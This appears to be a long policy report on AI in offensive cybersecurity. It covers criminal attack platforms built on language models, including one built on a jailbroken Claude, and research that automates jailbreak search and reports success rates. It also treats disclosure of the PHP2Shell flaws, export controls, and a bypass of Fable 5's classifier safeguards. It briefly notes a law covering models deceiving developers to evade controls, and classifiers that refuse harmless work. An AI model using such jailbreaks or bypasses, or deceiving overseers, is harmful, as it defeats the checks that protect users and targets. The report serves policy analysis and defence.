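Newer testing tools use a language model to choose and run existing security programs. HexStrike AI, for example, coordinates more than 150 of them. Its developers meant it for red teams and researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Shortly after its release, people on criminal forums discussed how to use it against flaws that the software company Citrix had just announced, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities* (2025). These discussions don't prove that an attack succeeded, but they show that defenders may have little time to fix newly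 announced flaws.

The evidence of real use is better for CyberStrikeAI, another open-source platform. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a suspected Russian-speaking attacker used it in a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, devices that protect company networks. The security firm Team Cymru linked the platform to the campaign through an internet address that the attacker had used to search for vulnerable devices. SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks* reports that the campaign breached hundreds of firewalls. Team Cymru saw the platform running at 21 addresses in January and February 2026, though some may have belonged to legitimate testers.

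According to the security company Arete, the FBI has since warned of criminals using ARTEX, an open-source framework that takes directions in ordinary language. Arete doubts that AI can replace technical skill, and concluded from the FortiGate campaign that AI mainly helps attackers work more efficiently at scale. That efficiency is still a serious advantage for someone trying thousands of poorly maintained devices.

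### A platform built on Claude

Criminals can also build an attack tool from an AI model sold for ordinary work. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim who did this with Claude. Trim began in March 2026 by posting a free tutorial on getting Claude Opus to help with attacks it would normally refuse. He said he was new to the forum and wanted to earn its members' trust.

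On 21 June Trim returned with a product called AI Pentest Checker. It scans a website for security flaws and, by his account, delivers a report in under ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 works on the most serious flaws, another model, GLM-5, writes up how to exploit them, and 14 conventional scanning programs do other parts of the work. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help him make money from the product.

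Trim did not need stolen weights or access to Anthropic's internal systems. His tutorial directed readers to a reseller selling keys to Claude for $4, and *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trim bought one himself. He also said that he had adapted the product's instructions to Claude from a leaked copy of the instructions Anthropic gives Fable 5, a more capable model. Maor considers this a significant escalation, because someone who knows the exact wording of a model's rules can look for gaps in them. But a model's refusals also come from its training, which the leaked text would not reveal.

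Most of this account comes from Trim's own posts, and he was trying to sell the product. Maor names no victims and reports no test of it. The package also includes so many conventional scanners that it is hard to tell how much Claude added. The case is better evidence that criminals want such platforms and can assemble them quickly than that this one works well.

Anthropic has one advantage over Fortra, because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic or its partners control. If Anthropic finds a criminal using an account, it can close the account, and the platform then stops working until its operator gets another key. But Trim had already told his readers what to do if Claude refused. They could switch to other models, or rent a server for a few dollars an hour and run a downloadable model with its refusals removed. They wouldn't need an account with that model's developer, so the developer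 couldn't cut them off.

### Publishing ways to train attackers

Researchers face a similar problem when they publish their work. Anthropic released the auditing tool Petri for free because it wanted more people to audit models, and the UK AI Security Institute used an early version in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri sets up and records conversations, but users have to supply the auditor model, so the release probably gave criminals little new attacking skill.

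A paper on how to train an attacker reveals more. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the chip company NVIDIA trained a red-teaming model meant to pursue any goal described in plain language. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model that had already received safety training. A larger model wrote examples of each goal and criteria for judging success, and the researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the small model for attacks that met those criteria.

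The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training. On unfamiliar goals, the same version of the attacker improved only from 21% to 29%, though another version reached 38%. The researchers scored unfamiliar goals by a different method, which could overstate or understate success, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 85%. The targets were small models, so it's unclear how the attacker would do against a leading commercial one.

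In their ethics statement, Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming methods carry dual-use risks, but argue that, on balance, knowing about these methods and having access to them helps developers build less vulnerable systems. This is plausible, since OpenAI made GPT-5.6 more robust by training it on GPT-Red's attacks. But OpenAI did so without releasing GPT-Red, and the NVIDIA researchers left it to future work to test whether their own model's attacks can improve a target's defences. The modest results on unfamiliar goals are a better reason to think that publication did little harm.

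*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) increases the hazard because it automates the design of attack systems. The researchers gave GPT-5 a small collection of existing attack programs and their success rates, and asked it to write better ones. They tested each new batch and added the best program to the collection for the next round. Within six rounds, the search produced a program that succeeded on 96% of harmful requests in a standard test against Llama-2-7B, compared with 60% for the best earlier method.

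Programs designed this way also worked on commercial models that were not part of the search. They succeeded on 100% of requests against GPT-5.1, 88% against GPT-5.2, and 48% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models were available by the end of 2026, but many products keep using older ones for months.

Yuan and colleagues concede in the AgenticRed ethics statement that automation might make it easier to build sophisticated jailbreaking systems, but they judge that the contribution "substantially outweighs its risks". Their reasons are that the method lets safety researchers find problems before a model's release and that it shows how evolutionary search can advance science. They promise to release the code, the best attack programs and a collection of failed attacks once a journal or conference accepts the paper.

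The scientific reason supports publishing the method and results, but it does not require releasing the best programs. Releasing them would save time for both safety researchers and criminals. The ethics statement does not mention warning the companies whose models the programs broke. A warning would have given those companies a head start.

Yuan and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence on how much publication matters. GPT-5 repeatedly used techniques from published research, such as attack templates, which appeared in all ten rounds of one search. This suggests that the programs contained few ideas that a well-read attacker couldn't find elsewhere. But when the researchers removed one strong method, based on an earlier paper, from the starting collection, the search stopped improving after the second round. Replacing GPT-5 with a weaker model, DeepSeek-R1, also gave worse results.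 Published attacks therefore give automated systems a better place to start, in addition to informing human readers, and those systems will probably use them better as models improve.

### Copying skill from a model's answers

Someone who can use a model may be able to copy some of its skill without getting its weights or training data. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't have to work out those answers independently.

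In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models distilled from its reasoning model R1, which it had used to prepare about 800,000 training examples for them. DeepSeek found that one small model learned to reason much better from such examples than from reinforcement learning applied to it directly. If attacking skill transfers the same way, copying a red-teaming model could cost far less than the large training run that produced GPT-Red.

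DeepSeek was copying its own model, but others may copy a model without its developer's permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation comes from a competitor. It mostly concerned general skills such as coding and tool use, so it doesn't show how well someone could copy a skill that a developer had deliberately restricted.

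Smaller experiments suggest that willingness to attack is easier to copy than ability. A few hundred examples from another model, plus some reinforcement learning, made *ANCHOR*'s auditor willing to plan crimes. A similar number of examples mostly made EleutherAI's models more reliable at exploits they could already find. A student may need far more examples to learn something new, and collecting them would give the developer more chances to notice.

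A developer can limit distillation by limiting who sees the model's answers. Outsiders can't query GPT-Red, so they have only the few attacks that OpenAI has published. A model offered to many customers is easier to distill. If it refuses to write exploits, someone trying to copy it has to get past the refusals thousands of times, but a vetted customer with permission to request exploits could save them as training data. Large public collections of successful attacks would carry a similar risk, since anyone could train on them without querying a model.

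### Refusals in downloadable models

A model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, which adjusts some of its weights but usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Someone who has downloaded the weights can adjust them again to remove the refusals. As with a stolen copy, the developer can't see this happening or filter the requests.

Researchers remove a model's refusals for legitimate reasons, such as measuring its attacking skill. Padmakumar and colleagues chose a safety-trained model partly to show that even such a model could become an effective attacker. Removing refusals takes little work, so a developer's safety training protects people much less once the model's weights are public.

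Some downloadable models give dangerous help even when no one has removed their refusal training. In September 2026 the AI company Scale tested six models with 1,849 human-written requests for help with cyberattacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the most permissive, an open-weight model, gave usable offensive help on 44% of them. Every leading closed model in the test stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. A language model scored the responses. Each request was a single message, so a persistent attacker might get more help from any of the models.

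Releasing the weights of a red-teaming model would be even worse, because attackers would have no refusals to remove. A general model as good at coding as Mythos Preview could also be dangerous. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so skills that are rare today may soon be more widely available.

### The case for openness

Supporters of openness point out that outsiders can't check a company's safety claims without good tools. A company has an interest in reporting good results, and its own tests may miss things, as Petri did when it elicited far less criminal help from Claude Haiku 4.5 than *ANCHOR* did. If the *ANCHOR* framework were private, other companies would find it harder to run the same test on their own products.

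Openness also helps defenders who can't afford a red team. Oathout and colleagues argue that most people who ask an AI model for security help are developers, students or defenders. Refusing to help with common skills does little good. If a leading model won't explain how a port scanner finds open connections on a network, a defender loses help and an attacker asks a more permissive model.

The argument is weaker for rarer skills. Any criminal can find a port scanner, but very few could write a working exploit for a modern web browser, and a free model that wrote one for them would add a great deal to what they could do. A tool that contains nothing new can also add to the harm by making attacks easier. Experts could do everything Cobalt Strike did without it, but the National Crime Agency found that illegal copies let people with little or no technical expertise carry out damaging attacks.

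Wide defence also depends on defenders acting first. A company can test its own systems with a new tool on the day it comes out, but it may need weeks to repair what it finds. Many organisations will never run the test, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. Publishing the tool a few months after warning the affected companies would reduce the attacker's advantage with little inconvenience to researchers, though it would not help people who never install updates.

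What a developer publishes matters more than whether it is "open" in general. An auditing framework like Petri gives outside testers most of what they need and adds little to a criminal's skill. Results and general methods are also fairly safe to share when, as with GPT-Red, few others have the computing power to repeat the work. Releasing the weights of a model that attacks as well as GPT-Red would be much harder to justify. Fortra could at least ask hosting companies to take down cracked copies of its program, but a downloaded model can run on a private machine where outsiders would not see it.

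## Deciding what to do with the flaws that are found

An overseer's findings are dangerous even if its developer guards the model perfectly. A report that explains how to break into a program, or how to make an AI agent leak private data, is as useful to a criminal as to the engineer fixing the problem. Somebody therefore has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how much to say. The security industry has developed customs for this over decades, and two cases in late 2026 strained them.

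### Coordinated disclosure

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maker and sets a deadline, which keeps the maker from ignoring the report. The maker writes a fix, and the details become public once users can install it. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, normally gives makers 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, to give users time to install it.

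Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret under an embargo until publication. Users meanwhile stay exposed without knowing it, which is acceptable only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw themselves. The fix can also reveal the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Makers therefore try to get the fix to as many users as possible at the same time.

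### When a government finds the flaw

A government that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it for spying. The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current rules in November 2017. Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board, including Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, State and the CIA, and the NSA runs the secretariat.

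An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret, and the other agencies have five working days to say whether they agree. If they can't reach agreement, the board votes, and an agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. If the flaw is to be disclosed, the product's maker should normally hear within seven working days. Each year, the board reviews any decision to keep a flaw secret.

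The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, what harm they could do with it, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations, and asks whether agencies could get the same result another way. It also considers relations with companies and allies. The rules don't specify how much weight each consideration should get.

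Some flaws never reach the board. Under the rules, agreements with foreign governments or private companies can restrict what the government may disclose, so a contractor can sell an agency an exploit on condition that the agency keeps it secret. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. The process also skips flaws that government researchers already intend to disclose quickly.

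Critics object to these exemptions, to the secrecy, and to the NSA's central role. They usually cite EternalBlue as an example of what can go wrong when an agency keeps a flaw. Published figures don't settle the matter. Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had kept in earlier years, but the government did not say how many it was still keeping. Defenders reply that disclosure can also do harm. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued in 2014 that it can mean giving up intelligence that would stop a terrorist attack, though he also opposed building a huge stockpile.

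Much of this dispute depends on how often two people find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of RAND studied about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. Herr, Schneier and Morris put the figure at 15% to 20% in *Taking Stock* (2017), using a different sample of more than 4,300 flaws. If an agency kept a flaw for five years, the chance of someone else finding it would be 25% at a constant rate of 5.7% a year and 67% at a constant rate of 20%. Both estimates predate AI models that can search code for flaws.

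### The PHP flaws

Some 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. In the first, if a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. On one type of server, an attacker could trigger this before any of the website's own code ran. The second could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, which a later request might use.

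The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed signs of the memory-limit flaw in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody had a working exploit. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't choose one. The work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls a structural failure.

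The security company Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the programme gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. PHP's developers had known about the weakness for two years, but it took attacking skill to show them how serious it was. Once Calif demonstrated with a working exploit that an attacker could take over a server, the Foundation ended the delay and made the fix its top priority.

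| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit. |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the same underlying fault. |
| 24 August | Wiz, another security company, reports more ways to exploit it. |
| 16 October | Chainguard, a company that distributes secured software, hears that a PHP flaw is coming and finds it the same night. |
| 17 October | Security researchers see the first attempts to exploit the flaws. |
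| 20 October | The flaws' reference numbers circulate online. |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix. |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | The PHP project releases the fix, a day earlier than planned. |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency confirms that attackers have exploited the flaws. |

The embargo had to include many people because the PHP project publishes only source code. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains that most users get PHP from distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, each of which had to prepare its own version of the fix. The team also told Cloudflare and similar companies so they could filter out attacks on sites that were slow to update. One board member of the Foundation said close to 100 companies were involved.

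As the leak spread, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Foundation believes the video helped others develop exploits even after Calif deleted it. The Foundation checked several supposed exploits circulating and found none that worked.

### The broken embargo

Chainguard's early release caused the bitterest argument, which Barnes (2026) describes in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that other companies had confirmed attacks, much was already public, and his own company had found the flaw and built an exploit with very little effort. He argued that disclosure guidelines allow an early release once attacks have begun. Nils Adermann, the Foundation board member, replied that people had only been probing for the flaw and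 that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. Barnes agrees with Adermann because somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ended at the first probe would never last.

Lorenc's worry had some basis. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that Amazon saw some exploitation before the official release, by attackers who had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. But Chainguard's release was hard to justify, because it protected Chainguard's users about six hours sooner while letting any attacker study the fix before most other users had it.

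How Chainguard found the flaw matters more for future embargoes. By Lorenc's account, one of the original researchers told the company only that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard's staff found the flaw with their own tools and a leading AI model, using a basic prompt asking for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. If that is typical, a rumour about which program has a flaw may be nearly as useful to an attacker as a description of the flaw. An embargo would then offer little protection if the program's name leaked, even if the details stayed secret.

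### The harm that followed

The mass attack that many people expected did not happen. Whittaker credits the embargo, which he thinks largely held, but also says the flaws were hard to exploit. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that attackers had not compromised any WordPress site by 30 October.

More selective attacks succeeded. Arghire reports that attackers took full control of some Palo Alto Networks firewalls. One security company had seen at least six successful exploitations, according to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026). Another company, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign that combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux and reached servers affiliated with the US government. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reports that 24 firewalls were compromised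 and that the attackers had targets in four countries. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a separate case in which attackers got password data and login secrets from a European government body and showed signs of having used AI agents.

The precautions also caused disruption, as companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The limited damage doesn't prove that it had, because the shutdowns and filters may have prevented attacks. The danger also continues. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never be fixed.

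*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That is probably true of the exploit, but a human developer had noticed one of the flaws in 2024, and some attackers had a working method before most users had the fix.

AI has also increased the number of reports that people have to check. Since July, the PHP security team has published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. An overseer that finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them creates a growing list of unfixed flaws that somebody has to keep secret.

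### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before telling the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies also moved their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

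The US government had already started to act. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. The Record reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat.

Ordinary coordinated disclosure would have been hard here. PHP has maintainers who can write a fix, but a weak algorithm may be built into products from thousands of companies, each of which has to replace it. Publishing the method early would give attackers a long time to use it. Even a complete replacement would not protect old messages, because an attacker who recorded encrypted traffic years ago could still decrypt it once the method was known. If Chainguard's experience is a guide, naming the algorithms might have been enough for others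 with strong models to find the weaknesses.

Secrecy also causes problems. Organisations that use the affected algorithms can't tell how urgently they need to act, and independent cryptographers can't check the companies' judgement that the threat is not immediate. Rumours also spread when details are withheld. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the announcement, although the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

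A government that is told about a flaw first could also exploit it. The NSA, for example, both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process governs what the US government does with flaws it knows about, but it doesn't cover whether a company should report a flaw or when it should publish. Two companies made such discoveries at about the same time, so others may too, and the longer a flaw is kept secret, the more time they have to find it.

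### How flaws in AI models differ

Coordinated disclosure relies on someone being responsible for fixing the flaw. When the PHP team wrote a fix, every distributor could adapt it. A flaw in AI models can affect products from several companies that share no code, so each company has to retrain its own model. Many of GPT-Red's attacks were specific to one model, but OpenAI found that attacks imitating a model's own reasoning work reliably against a wide range of models. In its announcement, OpenAI says it disclosed the vending-machine flaws but doesn't mention warning other companies about the imitation attacks.

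It is also harder to say when the flaw is fixed. A software patch usually closes a particular hole, whereas retraining makes an attack work less often. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 failed about a sixth as often as the company's best released model from four months earlier. Even with improvements that large, a finder who waits for a complete fix before publishing might never publish. The finder and the developer would have to agree in advance on an acceptable success rate for the attack.

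Retraining usually takes longer than writing a patch, though the difference can be smaller than expected. The PHP fix was released 71 days after Calif's report. Developers can add a filter while they retrain, much as Cloudflare blocked attacks on websites that had not updated. But the filter has to recognise the attack in many different wordings.

Old models are a lasting problem, since GPT-Red's stored attacks worked better on older models than on newer ones. The PHP team helped coordinate fixes for versions it no longer supported. An AI company can do something similar by filtering requests to an old model, or it can withdraw the model. But it can't filter requests to weights that people have downloaded, or withdraw those weights. Publishing a jailbreak is riskier than publishing many software flaws because the text of the jailbreak is usually the exploit itself, and some of the models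 it works on will never be fixed.

### Reporting schemes for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI systems. Finders would use a standard form to describe the flaw, how to reproduce it and which systems it may affect. Companies would promise not to take legal action against people who test models in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer with a similar problem, the part that ordinary software disclosure lacks.

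Some companies already pay outsiders for jailbreaks. These programmes help the company that runs them but may do little for its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 programme for biological risks, for example, required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings. A tester who discovered that the same jailbreak worked on another company's model might be unable to warn that company without breaking the agreement.

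In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. This gives competing laboratories a way to warn each other, but outsiders can't judge how well it works because the reports are confidential. The agreement also does not bind companies outside the group, including the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models.

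Some places now require developers to report to governments, but mainly about incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but not during a test designed to provoke deception, so a developer would not have to report deception that an overseer caught in such a test.

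Developers that signed the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also agreed to give regulators reports on how they assessed a model's risks, so an auditor's findings can reach the authorities before anyone is hurt. The code asks for faster reports after serious incidents, within five days for a cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights. Neither the code nor the California law creates a service to pass a newly discovered jailbreak from one developer to all the others whose models it might break.

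## Limits on who may hold and use the skill

Governments have tried since 2013 to control exports of hacking tools, and AI companies have restricted access to their best hacking models since early 2026. Attackers and defenders need the same tools, so a rule based only on what a tool does obstructs both. Checking who wants the tool, and whether they have permission to attack the target, works better but is slow and fallible. For AI models, these checks also help for only a limited time, because downloadable models are only months behind the restricted ones.

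### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries to coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The controls bind exporters only once a member writes them into its own law. In 2013 the members, then 41 countries, added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the controls. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* traces the concern behind this addition to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using commercial products from the West.

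The members defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that also extracts or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. The controls covered equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and technology for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. In export law, "technology" includes technical information, so explaining how to build an exploit could require a licence.

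Security researchers objected that the rule described much of their own work. An exploit written to prove that a flaw is real defeats a device's protections just as a spy's exploit does. A researcher might have needed a licence before explaining an exploit to a software maker abroad, and a company might have needed one before sharing testing tools with one of its foreign offices. An opinion piece in The Hill warned that the rule would require licences for nearly anyone whose defensive work involved an export.

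Contributors to the legal site Just Security doubted that the controls drew a clear line. A security auditor may use a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, and a second tool to install it. The controls were meant to cover the installer but not the rootkit, and the contributors questioned whether the two differ.

### Exemptions for defenders

The United States published a draft of its own rule in 2015, then shelved it after protests from the security industry. It next tried to change the agreement, which required every member's consent. According to SecurityWeek, the members agreed to minor wording changes at their December 2016 meeting but rejected the American requests.

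They conceded a year later. The 2017 changes exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and products that only deliver ordinary software updates. CyberScoop reports that policy makers, industry and researchers broadly welcomed them. The first two exemptions depend on purpose, so an explanation of an exploit needs no licence when a researcher sends it to the software's maker, but may need one when a broker sells it to a foreign police force.

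The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the American rule in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. It includes an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception doesn't cover embargoed countries, and it is stricter for government customers in some others, such as China and Russia.

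The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that exporters can't use the exception if they have reason to know that someone will use the item to compromise information or computer systems. The rule covers only compromise without the owner's permission, since hired testers also compromise systems. This test is sensible, but it makes exporters judge each customer. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) says the exception depends so much on the facts of each case that it helps with only a narrow set of exports.

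### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the trade in spyware, software flaws and hacking for hire. Panagiotopoulos (2026), writing for Tech Policy Press, cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought such capabilities. In April 2025 the Process produced a code of practice, which 27 countries had signed by July 2026.

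The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is voluntary and non-binding. It addresses states as regulators of the companies that sell these tools, and as customers and users. Their role as customers may matter most, because a government can refuse to buy from careless sellers without defining a hacking tool in law. But the code doesn't apply to governments that haven't signed it, and a broker like the one that bought Peter Williams's stolen exploits can sell to them.

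Companies have no equivalent code yet, though Britain and France have started consulting on one. The Record reports a common criticism that the companies taking part aren't the ones whose products cause concern. In *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, Paulus (2025) thinks the code is a first step toward strong action but that much remains to be done.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What decides how it applies |
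|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar controls, 2013 | Exporters, through each member's law | What the tool does |
| Wassenaar exemptions, 2017 | The same exporters | Mainly why they are sharing it |
| US rule, 2021 | Exporters under US law | The destination, the customer and the expected use |
| Pall Mall code, 2025 | Nobody; signatory states make promises | How a state regulates, buys and uses the tools |

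### Why a definition by function fails

The later rules had to include purpose and permission as criteria because neither is visible in a program's code. Cobalt Strike does the same things on a hospital's network whether or not the hospital hired the person running it.

AI models make it even harder to define controlled tools by what they do. The Wassenaar controls apply to tools "specially designed" for intrusion software. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general training, so the controls might not cover the model even though it writes exploits. OpenAI did design GPT-Red to attack, but it mostly writes text for other models to read, which the drafters did not have in mind in 2013. A definition broad enough to cover both models would probably also cover every good coding model.

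An AI company is better placed than an arms exporter to apply a test of purpose. The exporter cannot monitor a tool once it ships, but the company keeps control of a model that runs on its own servers. It can therefore use gated access, which means checking users before they start and monitoring what they do afterwards.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took this approach in April 2026, when it decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. The company's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 other launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The partners were supposed to find and repair flaws before anyone else had a comparable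 model.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners soon found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. In June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations. So vetted users did use the model, but the count doesn't measure how many of the flaws they fixed or how many a weaker model would have found.

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of approved defenders. Fable has the same hacking skill as Mythos, but smaller models called classifiers monitor its conversations and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. Blocked requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

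Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as what it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should get answers only to these requests, and would need a much better jailbreak to get Fable to write a chain of exploits. The margin also causes the model to refuse ordinary work from legitimate users.

### An export ban on a chatbot

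Three days after the release, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested older models on the same work, and all of them could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7.

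Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the bypass look minor. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have heard mainly one side.

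Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports criticism of both the order and Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". The security researcher Peter Girnus replied in effect that Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a weapon. Girnus also pointed out that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the 1990s limits on strong encryption, had generally failed.

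Nationality is a poor test of danger. Under the order's terms an American criminal could have kept using Fable, while a British hospital's security team could not. Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would ask four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
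- how much work it takes to use
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's method would score low on the first, since weaker models could do the same work. A scale like this would give governments a better basis for deciding whether to act than the mere fact that someone has found a jailbreak.

### Who gets approved

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a standing application scheme for security work, has three levels of access. Since October, these have covered Mythos as well as the company's other recent models.

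| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for an organisation |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

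Individuals must show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. Access normally covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients.

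Every level bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally keeps users' data, for 30 days in the case of Mythos. People review activity that its automatic systems flag as suspicious. Some approved organisations are exempt from data retention, which makes misuse of their accounts harder to investigate.

Other customers can benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. Since August, a product called Claude Security has used Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a repair can't ask for an exploit, though a skilled reader can still learn from the repair where the flaw was.

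### OpenAI's trusted access

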